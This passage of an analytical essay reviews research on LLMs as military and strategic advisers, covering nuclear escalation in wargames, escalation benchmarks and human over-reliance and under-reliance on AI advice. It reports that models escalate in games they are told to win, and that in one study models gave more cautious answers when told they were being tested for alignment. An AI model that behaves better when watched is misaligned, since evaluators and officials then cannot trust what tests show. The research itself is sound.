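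Touchent's experiment provides indirect support. Claude Sonnet launched the unnecessary strike in 93 per cent of runs when told to reason in English, but in only 37 per cent when given the same English prompt and told to reason in Japanese. Its Japanese reasoning often mentioned the moral consequences of killing millions, which were not in the prompt. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons includes more of the victims' experience, though he could not inspect the training data. The pattern did not hold for every model, and five of the nine launched in most runs regardless of language.

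Training texts alone cannot explain the differences between models, since developers draw on much the same published literature. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint comes from its training on human approval, which he argues makes models hold back until the pressure is high enough. He has no access to OpenAI's training records, so this remains a guess. Panda and Reddie misreport his hypothesis as a claim that such training makes models escalate.

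### What would people have done?

Payne contrasts the models with real leaders, who have not used nuclear weapons since 1945. This is a poor comparison because nobody dies in the game. Panda and Reddie mention that, anecdotally, people in wargames also seem more willing to use nuclear weapons than real decision-makers are. A fair baseline would come from people playing the same game under the same rules, but Payne's study does not include one.

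*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared older LLMs with national security experts in the same simulated crisis between the United States and China, which offered no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes in the scenario considerably affected the models' choices. These results are a reason to expect current models to differ from experts, but they can't show by how much.

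Panda and Reddie's main objection, which would remain even with a good baseline, is that treating games between LLMs as wargames is a "category error". They regard wargames as a way to study human judgement, and games between LLMs produce evidence about LLMs but very little about how people would fight a nuclear war. Payne is more hopeful. He thinks simulations could become a powerful tool for studying crises if researchers check them against known patterns of human reasoning. Nobody has yet done this for nuclear crises, so Panda and Reddie have the stronger case on predicting human leaders. But their objection does not apply to a ministry that wants to know how its AI adviser behaves, because the ministry needs evidence about LLMs.

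### When the model only advises

The ministry would still need evidence about models that give advice. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) tested models that are now old by asking them for recommendations in foreign-policy scenarios. Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2 72B recommended significantly more escalation than the other models. The models often gave milder advice to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain.

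In 2026, Jensen and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington and the company Scale AI produced a follow-up study that included nuclear weapons. They wrote 151 scenarios, roughly half of them about escalation, and asked eight models to recommend one option from a list. They varied the country, added sentences that raised the pressure, and asked each question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force.

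Each model recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model. The rates of nuclear use are far below Payne's 95 per cent, partly because his figure is a share of games rather than answers. If a model had a 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons at each decision, about 47 per cent of games of Payne's average length would include nuclear use.

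The advice also varied by country. The models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. In the earlier benchmark, the models gave harsher advice to the United States than to China and Russia, but that benchmark covered escalation and intervention more generally. Jensen and colleagues do not call the differences bias, because countries' real policies differ too. In a small sample of answers they reviewed, a quarter of those for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. The differences are a problem only if the facts don't justify them, and the benchmark has no correct answers to check them against.

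Models often changed their advice when asked the same question again. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. On 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek-V3.2 did so on 42 per cent. An official who asked only once would not see this variation. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model, but it recommended nuclear use most often, at 1.9 per cent, and also "no escalation" most often, at 58 per cent.

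A benchmark can also make a model look more cautious than it would be in use. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to play a leader considering a full-scale war and rate their willingness to start it from 0 to 100. Half of the prompts began with the extra sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values". This lowered the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's rating fell. The chance of success was the strongest influence on 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but civilian casualties became the strongest influence on 12 when it was added, mainly because success counted for less. Ministers seeking advice will not include such a sentence, so evaluators who announce what they are testing may get safer answers than ministers will.

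| Study | Model's role | What the prompt asked for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne | Leader | Prevail in a crisis between nuclear powers | Tactical nuclear use or higher in 95% of games |
| Chupilkin | Leader | Decide whether to start a war to change another country's policy | Average willingness of 21 out of 100 |
| Touchent | Adviser | Win a board game | Unnecessary nuclear launch in 0 to 100% of English runs, depending on the model |
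| Jensen and colleagues | Adviser | Recommend one of five options | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers |

The instruction to win seems to affect models' aggression more than whether they play a leader or an adviser. The most aggressive results come from the two games with a winner. The two adviser studies also had different results, although they would have been similar if advising made models cautious and playing a leader made them aggressive. This conclusion is tentative because the studies used different models and measures, and none of them changed only the role.

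Role-play can also produce answers that a model would not give as an adviser. Touchent chose the board game because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when he asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. A refusal would leave a real leader without advice but would not push her towards war. But military planners often present problems as games, so the game results may apply to some real uses.

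Multiple-choice tests leave out answers that an adviser might give. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, the models chose it in 19 per cent of their answers on escalation. On arms control, they chose it in 14 of 24 answers, each time proposing conditional cooperation instead.

### People deciding with an AI adviser

None of these studies measured what people do with the advice. If a model recommends a nuclear threat, an experienced official may dismiss it, or she may start to treat such threats as a normal option because the model keeps suggesting them. Jensen and colleagues worry about the second possibility and want experiments on whether models' tendencies change human decisions. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* also calls for more wargames that show how teams of people and machines work under pressure. No results from such an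 experiment on a military crisis seem to have been published yet.

Such a game could give some teams an LLM adviser, others a human adviser and others none, and record each team's preferred move before and after the advice. It would cost much more than a game between LLMs, because experts' time is scarce and each team can face a crisis fresh only once. But it would answer Panda and Reddie's main objection, since the players would be human. They themselves suggest using LLMs to help players think through how an adversary might respond.

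## Do people trust AI advice too much or too little?

There are no experiments on military crises, so the best evidence on how people use AI advice comes from simpler problems. The results seem to conflict. People answering a quiz accepted most of the wrong answers a chatbot gave them, while soldiers choosing targets were warier of an AI system than of human analysts. The conflict comes partly from real differences between the tasks and partly from how the researchers counted.

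### Telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest of these experiments, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they played ten rounds with 7 or 10 seconds for each answer. In most rounds they gave a first answer, saw a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could then change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, but in both cases they set its recommendations to be right about half the time.

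Participants' use of the AI's advice depended on how much they knew about AI. Horowitz and Kahn combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into one score. People with the lowest score had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 25 per cent for those with a moderate score and 16 per cent for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that beginners are slightly averse to AI, that people who know a little rely on it too much, and that people who know a lot come closer to the right balance.

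However, the curve only shows how often people switched, and switching to a correct answer is a good use of advice. The participants who had done badly in practice provide better evidence of good judgement. Among those with little AI background, about half the switches were from a wrong answer to a right one, which is roughly what someone would achieve by guessing and then obeying the adviser. Among those with the most background, the share was nearly 70 per cent. The upper end of the curve is also less certain than the rest, because only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

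*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, who did the same task in 2025, with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's answer against the picture. When the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer about 8 per cent of the time and the survey group about 18 per cent, after adjustment for differences such as age and practice score. The cadets were better at resisting bad advice even though their average score for trust in AI was slightly higher (0.61 against 0.59, on a scale from 0 to 1).

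Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI explain the difference, though they say they cannot prove it. Timing could also explain it, because the public took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot and seen it make mistakes. Also, fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey. In this comparison, AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice, which is some evidence against the earlier study's explanation. But Kahn and colleagues tested only for a straight-line effect, so they could have missed one that rises and then falls.

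They also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, and conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. That figure is probably far too high. The 702 members of the public played five easy rounds each, and the AI gave advice in four-ninths of rounds, so they received advice in about 1,560 easy rounds. The researchers counted 1,592 rejections. They therefore seem to have counted every easy round with AI advice as a rejection, even when the AI agreed with a participant's correct first answer and the participant kept it. The AI was also right in only about half of the rounds, so if the 45 per cent figure were accurate, people would have rejected nine in ten of its correct recommendations.

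### Approving air strikes

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a paper in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, examines how soldiers respond to AI advice when choosing targets, a decision with higher stakes than identifying an aircraft in a survey. According to the abstract, which the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) reprinted in *AI for Military Support*, the researchers built a close replica of an AI system that recommends military targets and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and their property. The aversion weakened when the system explained its recommendations.

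*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes what appears to be the same research, which Shereshevsky carried out with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI system. The difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias, but Shereshevsky warns against concluding too much from a single study.

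An officer could show this pattern without disliking machines. In the decision model described earlier, a small difference in an adviser's accuracy changed whether to follow the advice only when the possible loss was much larger than the gain. Likewise, an officer who believes that human analysts are slightly more accurate than the AI will treat their advice much the same when few civilians are at risk, but very differently when many are. This is a mistake only if the officer's belief about the AI is wrong. It would also explain why more detail removed the difference, because an officer who can examine the evidence has less need to guess how reliable its source is.

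Officers can prefer human analysts to AI and still rely on AI too much. Suppose they approve 80 per cent of the strikes that analysts recommend and 65 per cent of those that an AI system recommends, when a careful review would approve half of each. They trust the AI less than the analysts but still approve too many of the strikes it recommends. For the same reason, explanations that make officers approve more AI recommendations improve their decisions only if the extra approvals are correct. According to the abstract, explanations led to more thoughtful evaluation, which is better evidence of improvement than a higher approval rate.

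Shereshevsky is more worried about the number of targets. In his illustration, a human-led process finds 100 lawful targets a year, while an AI system finds 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. An army that approved 90 per cent of the human-led targets but only 30 per cent of the AI's would still go from 90 strikes a year to 5,475. Its officers could be sceptical of every recommendation while the army as a whole came to depend on the system.

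### Following a chatbot on a quiz

The best evidence for over-reliance comes from three experiments with 1,372 people in total, reported in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026). Participants answered seven questions that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In a classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants could consult the chatbot GPT-4o as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation each time.

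In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could use the chatbot, which they opened for slightly more than half of the questions. When they opened it, they followed 93 per cent of its right answers and 80 per cent of its wrong ones. People working alone answered 46 per cent of questions correctly. People with the chatbot answered 71 per cent correctly when it was set to be right and 32 per cent when it was set to be wrong.

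Having the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65 to 77 on a 100-point scale, even though about half of its answers were wrong. Participants who happened to be shown more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

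The figure of 80 per cent overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the same wrong answers without it. The drop in accuracy is a better measure. People with a faulty chatbot scored 14.3 percentage points lower than people working alone. If all of that drop came from the 53 per cent of questions for which they opened the chatbot, the chatbot turned a right answer into a wrong one in about 27 of every 100 consultations.

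In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave tried to make people more careful. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after each question whether they had been right. They rejected 42 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20 per cent among the other participants. But when the chatbot was wrong, they answered only 46 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 64 per cent when they had to answer without it. Across both groups, people were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right.

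| Experiment | Participants | Task | How often the AI was right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults in nine countries | Identify aircraft | About half the time | People with a moderate AI background switched most often |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets and 702 members of the public | Identify aircraft | About half the time | Cadets switched to wrong advice 8% of the time, the public 18% |
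| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Approve or reject strikes | The outcome was approval, not accuracy | More approvals when the source was human |
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | 359 people in a laboratory | Answer trick questions | About half the time | People followed 80% of the wrong answers they asked for |

### Why the results differ

The experiments conflict less when their results are compared on a similar measure. The 18 per cent for the public in the aircraft task counts only people who changed their answer, while the 80 per cent in the quiz includes people who would have made the same mistake alone. The closest equivalent for the quiz is the estimate of 27 per cent, which is still higher than 18 per cent but much closer to it.

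The remaining gap may come from when people saw the advice. In the aircraft task, they gave an answer before seeing it, so following it meant admitting a mistake. In the quiz, they could open the chatbot before thinking about the question. Neither experiment varied this order, so they cannot show how much it matters.

People's confidence in their own ability also affects how much they rely on AI advice. In the survey by Horowitz and Kahn, participants who got every practice round wrong switched their answers after more than 25 per cent of AI recommendations, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect practice score. The practice rounds gave people feedback, so they had some idea of how good they were. Leaders seldom get such feedback on their strategic judgement, so their confidence may have little to do with their ability.

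The adviser's reputation also affects how people use it. Outside the laboratory, a chatbot usually gets short puzzles right, so following it is a sensible habit. The habit led people astray in the experiment because the experimenters planted errors. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a statistically better system can be the best choice. In the aircraft task, cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, although the description had no connection with how often the adviser was right. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a sign of well-judged trust, which it would be if the description were true. A government official could similarly trust a system too much because its supplier claims it has passed extensive tests.

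People may become less likely to catch an AI system's errors as it becomes more accurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Suppose an AI system is wrong 10 per cent of the time and its user catches half of the errors, so 5 per cent of its answers mislead her. A better system is wrong only 2 per cent of the time, but she no longer checks carefully and catches only one error in ten, so 1.8 per cent of its answers mislead her. She is misled less often overall, but any given error is nearly twice as likely to get past her, and in a nuclear crisis a single missed error might be disastrous.

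### Do people and AI do better together?

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled the results of 106 experiments and found that people with AI did better than people alone, but on average worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combinations fell short of the better of the two in tasks that involved making decisions, and did better in tasks that involved creating content. They also tended to gain when the people were better than the AI to begin with, and to lose when the AI was better. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) cites the study among evidence against an assumption leaders often make, that a person with an AI adviser will make better decisions than either would alone.

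The first quiz experiment helps to explain why. If q is the share of questions that the chatbot gets right, and people use it as they did in the experiment, their accuracy with the chatbot, in per cent, is

**31.5 + 39.5 × q**

| Chatbot's accuracy | Person alone | Person with chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 46% | 43% |
| 50% | 46% | 51% |
| 70% | 46% | 59% |
| 90% | 46% | 67% |

A chatbot helps the average participant if it is right more than about 36 per cent of the time. Above about 52 per cent, people who use it do worse than they would by copying all of its answers. The person and chatbot together do better than either alone only when the chatbot's accuracy is between those two figures. People would probably consult a chatbot more often after learning that it was right 90 per cent of the time, so the real loss from not copying every answer might be smaller.

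Most of that loss comes from people not asking the chatbot. Participants did not open it for nearly half of the questions, but when they did and it was right, they followed it 93 per cent of the time. The same group therefore relied on the chatbot too much, by accepting its answers with little checking, and too little, by often not asking when it could have helped.

The experiments in the meta-analysis were published before mid-2023, so they used much weaker AI than today's. The Kickstarter tournament described earlier used newer models, but its results were similar, since teams of people and models did not beat the best model alone. The meta-analysis suggests that if AI is better than people at a task, as it now is at ranking Kickstarter projects, adding a person will usually make the decisions less accurate.

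This is a weaker argument for removing people from strategic decisions than it may seem. Researchers can choose the better of the two because they know the correct answers, but a minister deciding whether to impose sanctions does not. She may also have information that the AI lacks, unlike most participants in laboratory tasks.

### Blaming the wrong adviser

People could correct their reliance over time if they learned which advice had failed, but this is hard to learn when results come late and several advisers have contributed. Suppose a leader's plan works only if both of her advisers are right, and one is right 90 per cent of the time and the other 60 per cent. The plan fails 46 times in 100. The weaker adviser is wrong in 40 of those failures and the stronger in only 10, with both wrong in 4. The leader sees only that the plan failed, so she could dismiss the stronger adviser and keep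 the one who was wrong in most of the failures.

Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied this problem with a naval game. Each player commanded five aircraft and had to protect one aircraft carrier while attacking another. Once a minute, one AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to send to defend and another how many to send to attack. Players made each decision within 30 seconds and saw a final score after at most seven minutes. The researchers analysed data from 26 people, who each played six games.

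The defensive adviser hurt players' scores more than the offensive adviser did. It recommended launching the defenders immediately and in a group, but players scored higher when they launched them late and a few at a time. The timing of the attack mattered less. After a bad game, however, many players delayed their attack, against the offensive adviser's advice, and kept a defensive strategy that was hurting their scores more. Parakh and Feigh suggest that players blamed their losses on having too few aircraft in reserve, so they held back the attack instead of changing how they defended.

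The study is small, and the researchers inferred what players blamed from what they changed. Part of the result also follows from how the researchers selected the games. Their main analysis of attack timing covers only pairs of games in which a player kept the same defensive strategy, so any change had to be in the attack. They found a similar pattern when they allowed some changes in the defence. Players were also much more likely to delay an early attack after a loss than after a success, so they were probably reacting to the result.

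Players had an unusually good chance to learn in this game, because they could watch the battle and try again within minutes. A government that takes an AI system's advice on sanctions may wait two years for a result, and by then the officials who asked for the advice may have moved on. The government may also have had advice from diplomats, intelligence agencies and allies, so officials could easily blame the AI for a diplomat's mistake, or keep using a bad system because somebody else took the blame.

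### How far are these tasks from strategic decisions?

The tasks in these studies are very far from strategic decisions. Participants in the aircraft task had a few seconds to match a picture with three features. Each quiz question had one correct answer, which a careful person could find in a few minutes without outside information. Approving a strike is closer, because lives depend on it and the evidence is uncertain, but the officer only approves or rejects one target in a war that somebody else has decided to fight. None of these people had to choose among long-term plans or allow for an opponent who would react to their choice. They also decided alone, whereas a leader usually has staff who can object. We therefore can't use the percentages to estimate how often a cabinet or a board would follow bad advice.

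Lushenko came closer to strategy by surveying officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. He described AI systems that differed in purpose, precision and oversight, and asked how much the officers would trust each one in strategic-level decisions. They were more trusting when the AI had a non-lethal purpose, high precision, some human control and international oversight. These answers show what senior officers say they value in an AI system, but not how they would use its advice. Their stated trust may not predict their use, since cadets and civilians in the West Point study had nearly equal trust in AI but differed a good deal in how often they followed its mistakes.

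Some of the findings may still carry over to strategic decisions. Horowitz and Kahn found that people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to switch in the harder rounds, where the picture hid more of the aircraft. If people rely on advice more when they cannot check it, they may rely on it heavily in strategy, where little can be checked. The caution of the Israeli participants suggests the opposite, because strategic decisions often put many lives at risk. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

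These experiments also don't test what happens when people want a particular answer, as most leaders do. Participants in the quiz didn't care what the ball cost, so they had no reason to favor one answer over another except how convincing it was. Krafton's chief executive did want a particular answer from ChatGPT. He relied on it too little when it disagreed with him and too much when it helped him, so averaging the two would make his reliance look about right.

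## What does time pressure change?

Most people in those experiments had only seconds or minutes to decide, and a short deadline can change how someone uses advice. A leader has less time to form her own view and to check what an AI system tells her, and she may receive more advice than she can read. A deadline may also change the advice itself, since GPT-5.2 escalated far more in Payne's simulated crises when the game had a final turn.

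Relying more on AI under pressure can look like a failing, but it is sometimes the right response. Suppose a director and an AI system each estimate the value of a rival company. If their errors are independent and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the most accurate combination gives the AI's figure a weight of

**(her typical error)² ÷ [(her typical error)² + (the AI's typical error)²]**

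When the decision-maker has a week to work, her estimate is typically off by $100 million. The AI's is too, so she should move halfway to its figure. If she has only an afternoon, her typical error doubles to $200 million while the AI's stays the same, and the weight she should give the AI's figure rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

Having no time to check the AI's advice is a reason to rely on it less. Suppose that one time in ten the AI makes a $500 million mistake, perhaps by counting a subsidiary twice, and that an hour's checking would catch it. Without that hour, the AI's typical error is about $184 million instead of $100 million, and the weight the rushed director should give its estimate falls back to 0.54. That is only slightly more than she should give it if she had a week. If she trusts the AI because its past figures were good, she may be forgetting that somebody had time to correct them.

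Extra advice doesn't help with either problem if she doesn't have time to read it. The AI in the persuasion experiments wrote 294 words in under a second, but most people need more than a minute to read that many.

### Judging start-ups in three minutes

*AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints* tested how time limits and an LLM together affect a strategic judgement. Kanis and colleagues recruited 410 people online who had held jobs with responsibility for business strategy, and analysed the answers of 348. Each person watched the Kickstarter videos of two start-ups, listed the pros and cons of each from an investor's point of view, and chose the one more likely to succeed. One start-up, which sold a water bottle with a filter, raised its money, delivered on time and later sold through ordinary retailers. The other, which sold a charging and storage unit for power sockets,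 did none of these.

Some participants had three minutes for each start-up, including watching the video, and then 20 seconds to choose. The rest had no time limit. Within each group, some also had a chatbot with transcripts of the videos, built on GPT-4o, now an old model. When asked for pros and cons, it gave ten of each, labelled with categories such as costs, marketing and market size.

| Average for each group | No limit, no chatbot | No limit, chatbot | Time limit, no chatbot | Time limit, chatbot |
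|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 87 | 85 | 105 | 71 |
| Chose the successful start-up | 62% | 66% | 54% | 65% |
| Categories covered, out of 20 for the two start-ups | 4.1 | 9.4 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Points listed per category | 2.4 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Score for feeling rushed | 2.1 | 2.6 | 4.3 | 5.6 |
| Score for information overload | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 3.5 |

According to the summary in *Can AI Do Strategy?*, time limits narrowed people's view of the problem, the LLM broadened it but made it shallower, and neither improved foresight. The first finding is solid. People with a time limit covered fewer categories than people without one, but made about as many points in each.

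The finding about the LLM is harder to interpret, because the researchers judged how people understood the problem by what they wrote down. The chatbot's sample answer has one pro and one con in each category, so anyone who copied from it would end up with a broad, shallow list whether or not they had thought about the problem. Kanis and colleagues warn managers about "copy-and-paste representations". The chatbot did draw attention to points that rushed people tend to miss, such as costs and competitors. Under the time limit, such points made up 30 per cent of the lists of people with the chatbot, compared with 13 per cent for people without it.

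The chatbot also took up time. Its sample answer is a little over 200 words, which takes most of a minute to read, and participants had three minutes to read it, watch the video and write their own list. People with both a chatbot and a time limit felt more rushed than any other group. They also seem to have written less, at roughly six points each, compared with about eight for people with a time limit but no chatbot. They remembered fewer of their own points and felt less ownership of their lists. A minister who has to defend her decision in parliament the next day would notice both losses.

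The claim that the LLM did not improve foresight is too strong. Among people with a time limit, those with the LLM chose the successful start-up 10.5 percentage points more often. With groups of this size, that result is compatible with anything from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of about 25. The planned sample could reliably detect only a gap of at least roughly 24 points, so the study could easily have missed a smaller but useful benefit.

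Everyone in the main study also judged the same two start-ups, so it tested only one particular decision. When the researchers repeated the task with a second pair of start-ups, a milk frother and an electric wagon, the chatbot significantly improved the choices of people with a time limit. They report this only in an endnote, and the special issue's summary leaves it out. Two pairs of start-ups are far too few to show that chatbots help strategists under time pressure in general, but the results point towards a benefit.

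The researchers excluded about 37 per cent of the people who had both a chatbot and a time limit, compared with under 8 per cent in each of the other groups. Many of those excluded had not used the chatbot or had not completed the task properly. With everyone included, the chatbot's lead falls from 10.5 points to about 7. The lower figure is probably the better guide for a government, which can't exclude officials who fail to manage a new tool during a crisis.

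The chatbot in Kanis and colleagues' experiment supplied arguments and wasn't instructed to predict a winner. In the Kickstarter tournament run by Csaszar and colleagues, newer models made the predictions themselves, and several beat the managers. A rushed person could read a prediction such as "the water bottle" in a second but would have nothing to check, and she wouldn't have time to check a list of 20 arguments. Kanis and colleagues' experiment doesn't show whether a prediction or a list of arguments would lead to better decisions.

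### Pathologists with ten seconds

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology professionals, most with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images of tissue. The participants judged 20 images alone, then judged them again two weeks later with an AI's estimate beside each one. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the others.

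The researchers measured reliance with a variant of the weight of advice:

**size of change ÷ (size of change + remaining distance to the advice)**

A doctor who first says 40 per cent, sees an AI estimate of 60 and settles on 50 scores 10 ÷ (10 + 10), or 0.5, the same as on the ordinary measure. The average score was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. A difference this large would arise by chance less than 2 per cent of the time.

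That increase, from a weight of 0.48 to 0.54, may have been sensible. Without AI, the doctors' average error rose from 13.6 percentage points to 15.3 when they had only ten seconds. If 0.48 was the right weight without the countdown, and the AI was equally good in both conditions, the formula for combining two estimates gives 0.54 as the right weight under the countdown, which is the weight the doctors used. The match is partly luck, since nobody knows whether 0.48 was right, but it shows that a rise of this size is not by itself evidence of bias. With AI, the average error was 11.7 points without the countdown and 12.2 with it, so rushed doctors with AI did better than unhurried doctors without it.

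Some of the rise could come from a flaw in the measure, which counts any change in an estimate as reliance, even a change away from the advice. If the doctor who first said 40 looks at the image again two weeks later, ignores the AI's 60 and says 35, she scores 5 ÷ (5 + 25), or 0.17. Hurried estimates are probably less consistent, so the countdown could raise the score without making anyone rely on the AI more. The experiment had no group that repeated the task without AI, so we can't tell how much of the change came from looking twice.

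Some genetic tests need a sample with at least 25 per cent tumour cells, so Rosbach and colleagues also counted how often the AI's advice moved a doctor's estimate across that threshold. The advice turned a right judgement into a wrong one 38 times in 560 and corrected a wrong one 29 times. The difference could easily be chance, but advice that made estimates more accurate on average did not clearly improve the yes-or-no judgement that depended on them. A leader who acts only when an estimate passes a threshold could have the same problem, because more accurate estimates will not improve her choice if they are no better near the threshold.

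The doctors made 19 of these harmful switches with the countdown and 19 without it. Their errors were larger in the rushed cases, at 28 points compared with 19, and the researchers conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. But with so few cases and such varied errors, this difference could be due to chance. Rosbach and colleagues cite one earlier study in which people depended on automation more under time pressure and another in which they depended on it less.

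Like the aircraft and quiz experiments, these two did not vary the timing of the advice. A better test would give some people the advice at the start and others after they had written down a first judgement, with and without a deadline. It would show whether rushed people rely on AI because they never formed a view or because they had no time to defend one.

The size of these effects won't carry over to strategy, where deadlines usually run to days or weeks. Krafton's chief executive had about a month between his colleague's warning and the dismissals. But Rosbach and colleagues point out that doctors' time pressure normally comes from the number of cases rather than from a countdown. That is closer to the situation of a minister who may have two weeks to decide on sanctions but only 40 minutes to spend on the papers.

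### The Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian speedboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship's Aegis system, which combines radar, computers and missiles, tracked the airliner as it climbed and picked up its civilian identification signal. The crew nevertheless told the captain, William Rogers, that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards them. He shot down the airliner with two missiles, killing nearly 300 people.

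Researchers often use the case as a warning against distrusting machines. In their study of West Point cadets, Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its output. Cox (2018) gives a more complicated account in *The Fog of War*, an official US Navy history. An operator had wrongly linked a military identification signal, probably from an F-14 on the ground, to the airliner. A sailor checked the flight schedule but missed the flight, partly because it had left 27 minutes late. Rogers then asked about the aircraft by its track number, 4474, and heard that it was descending at 450 knots. The report was correct for track 4474, but the computer had reassigned that number to a US Navy jet descending towards a carrier and moved the airliner to track 4131.

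Rogers therefore acted on a correct reading for the wrong aircraft, a mistake that the computer's renumbering helped to cause. He did not hear a correct identification and overrule it. The crew did overlook accurate data on their own screens, but this is weak evidence of algorithm aversion. It is better evidence that people miss errors when they have no time to check, since comparing the two track numbers would probably have exposed this one.

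David Carlson, who commanded the frigate USS Sides, made the opposite mistake. He watched the same aircraft and correctly judged that it was an airliner, but he assumed that the Vincennes had a better picture because of its Aegis radar. He therefore kept his assessment to himself when it was most valuable.

Carlson reached the right answer in the same few minutes, so lack of time can't be the whole explanation. The official inquiry, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*, cited stress from the fight with the boats and said that "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role. The crew expected an attack and interpreted the evidence to match. Rogers had also created some of the pressure by chasing the speedboats into Iranian waters, against standing orders. Cox reports that other officers in the area thought his aggressiveness had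 got him into the situation.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes three friendly-fire incidents involving the Patriot, a US Army missile-defence system, during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In two of them, the system misclassified coalition aircraft as threats and Patriot crews shot them down, killing three people. In the third, coalition forces mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site, so that incident isn't evidence that crews trusted the system too much.

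Army guidance made automatic engagement the Patriot's default, on the grounds that crews have very little time to decide about an incoming ballistic missile. Training consisted largely of rote drills, and the system had a good reputation from the 1991 Gulf War. In some of the incidents, the Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, which required a person to approve the launch, but crews had learned to judge their own speed by the system's, and they approved wrong identifications.

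The Navy trained its crews to make identifications themselves, while the Army trained crews using similar technology to trust the machine, and people died under both policies. A handful of disasters can't show which policy is safer, because that would require knowing how often each kind of crew was right. They do show that requiring a human decision gives little protection when the human has no time or training to question what is on the screen.

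### Does AI give leaders more time?

If AI can do a day's analysis in minutes, it could give leaders the time those crews lacked, but it could also lead them to decide sooner. The best real example is the Maven Smart System, software that helps US forces find and select targets by combining computer vision, machine learning and data from many sources.

Kahn and colleagues, citing a 2026 account by Manson, write that US Central Command reportedly used Maven extensively in the war with Iran. Information that once took hours or days to reach senior commanders arrived in minutes, and Maven was key to US forces' ability to attack thousands of targets in a short period. In earlier use, 20 people with Maven performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war.

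These figures show that analysis became much faster. Whether commanders had longer to think depends on how they used the time they saved. Suppose a commander must decide within 24 hours and the analysis takes 20, which leaves four hours to deliberate. If AI cuts the analysis to one hour and the deadline stays the same, she has up to 23 hours to deliberate. But if she decides five hours after the information comes in, she has the same four hours as before, and if she decides ten minutes after the analysis is ready, she has far less time than she did without AI.

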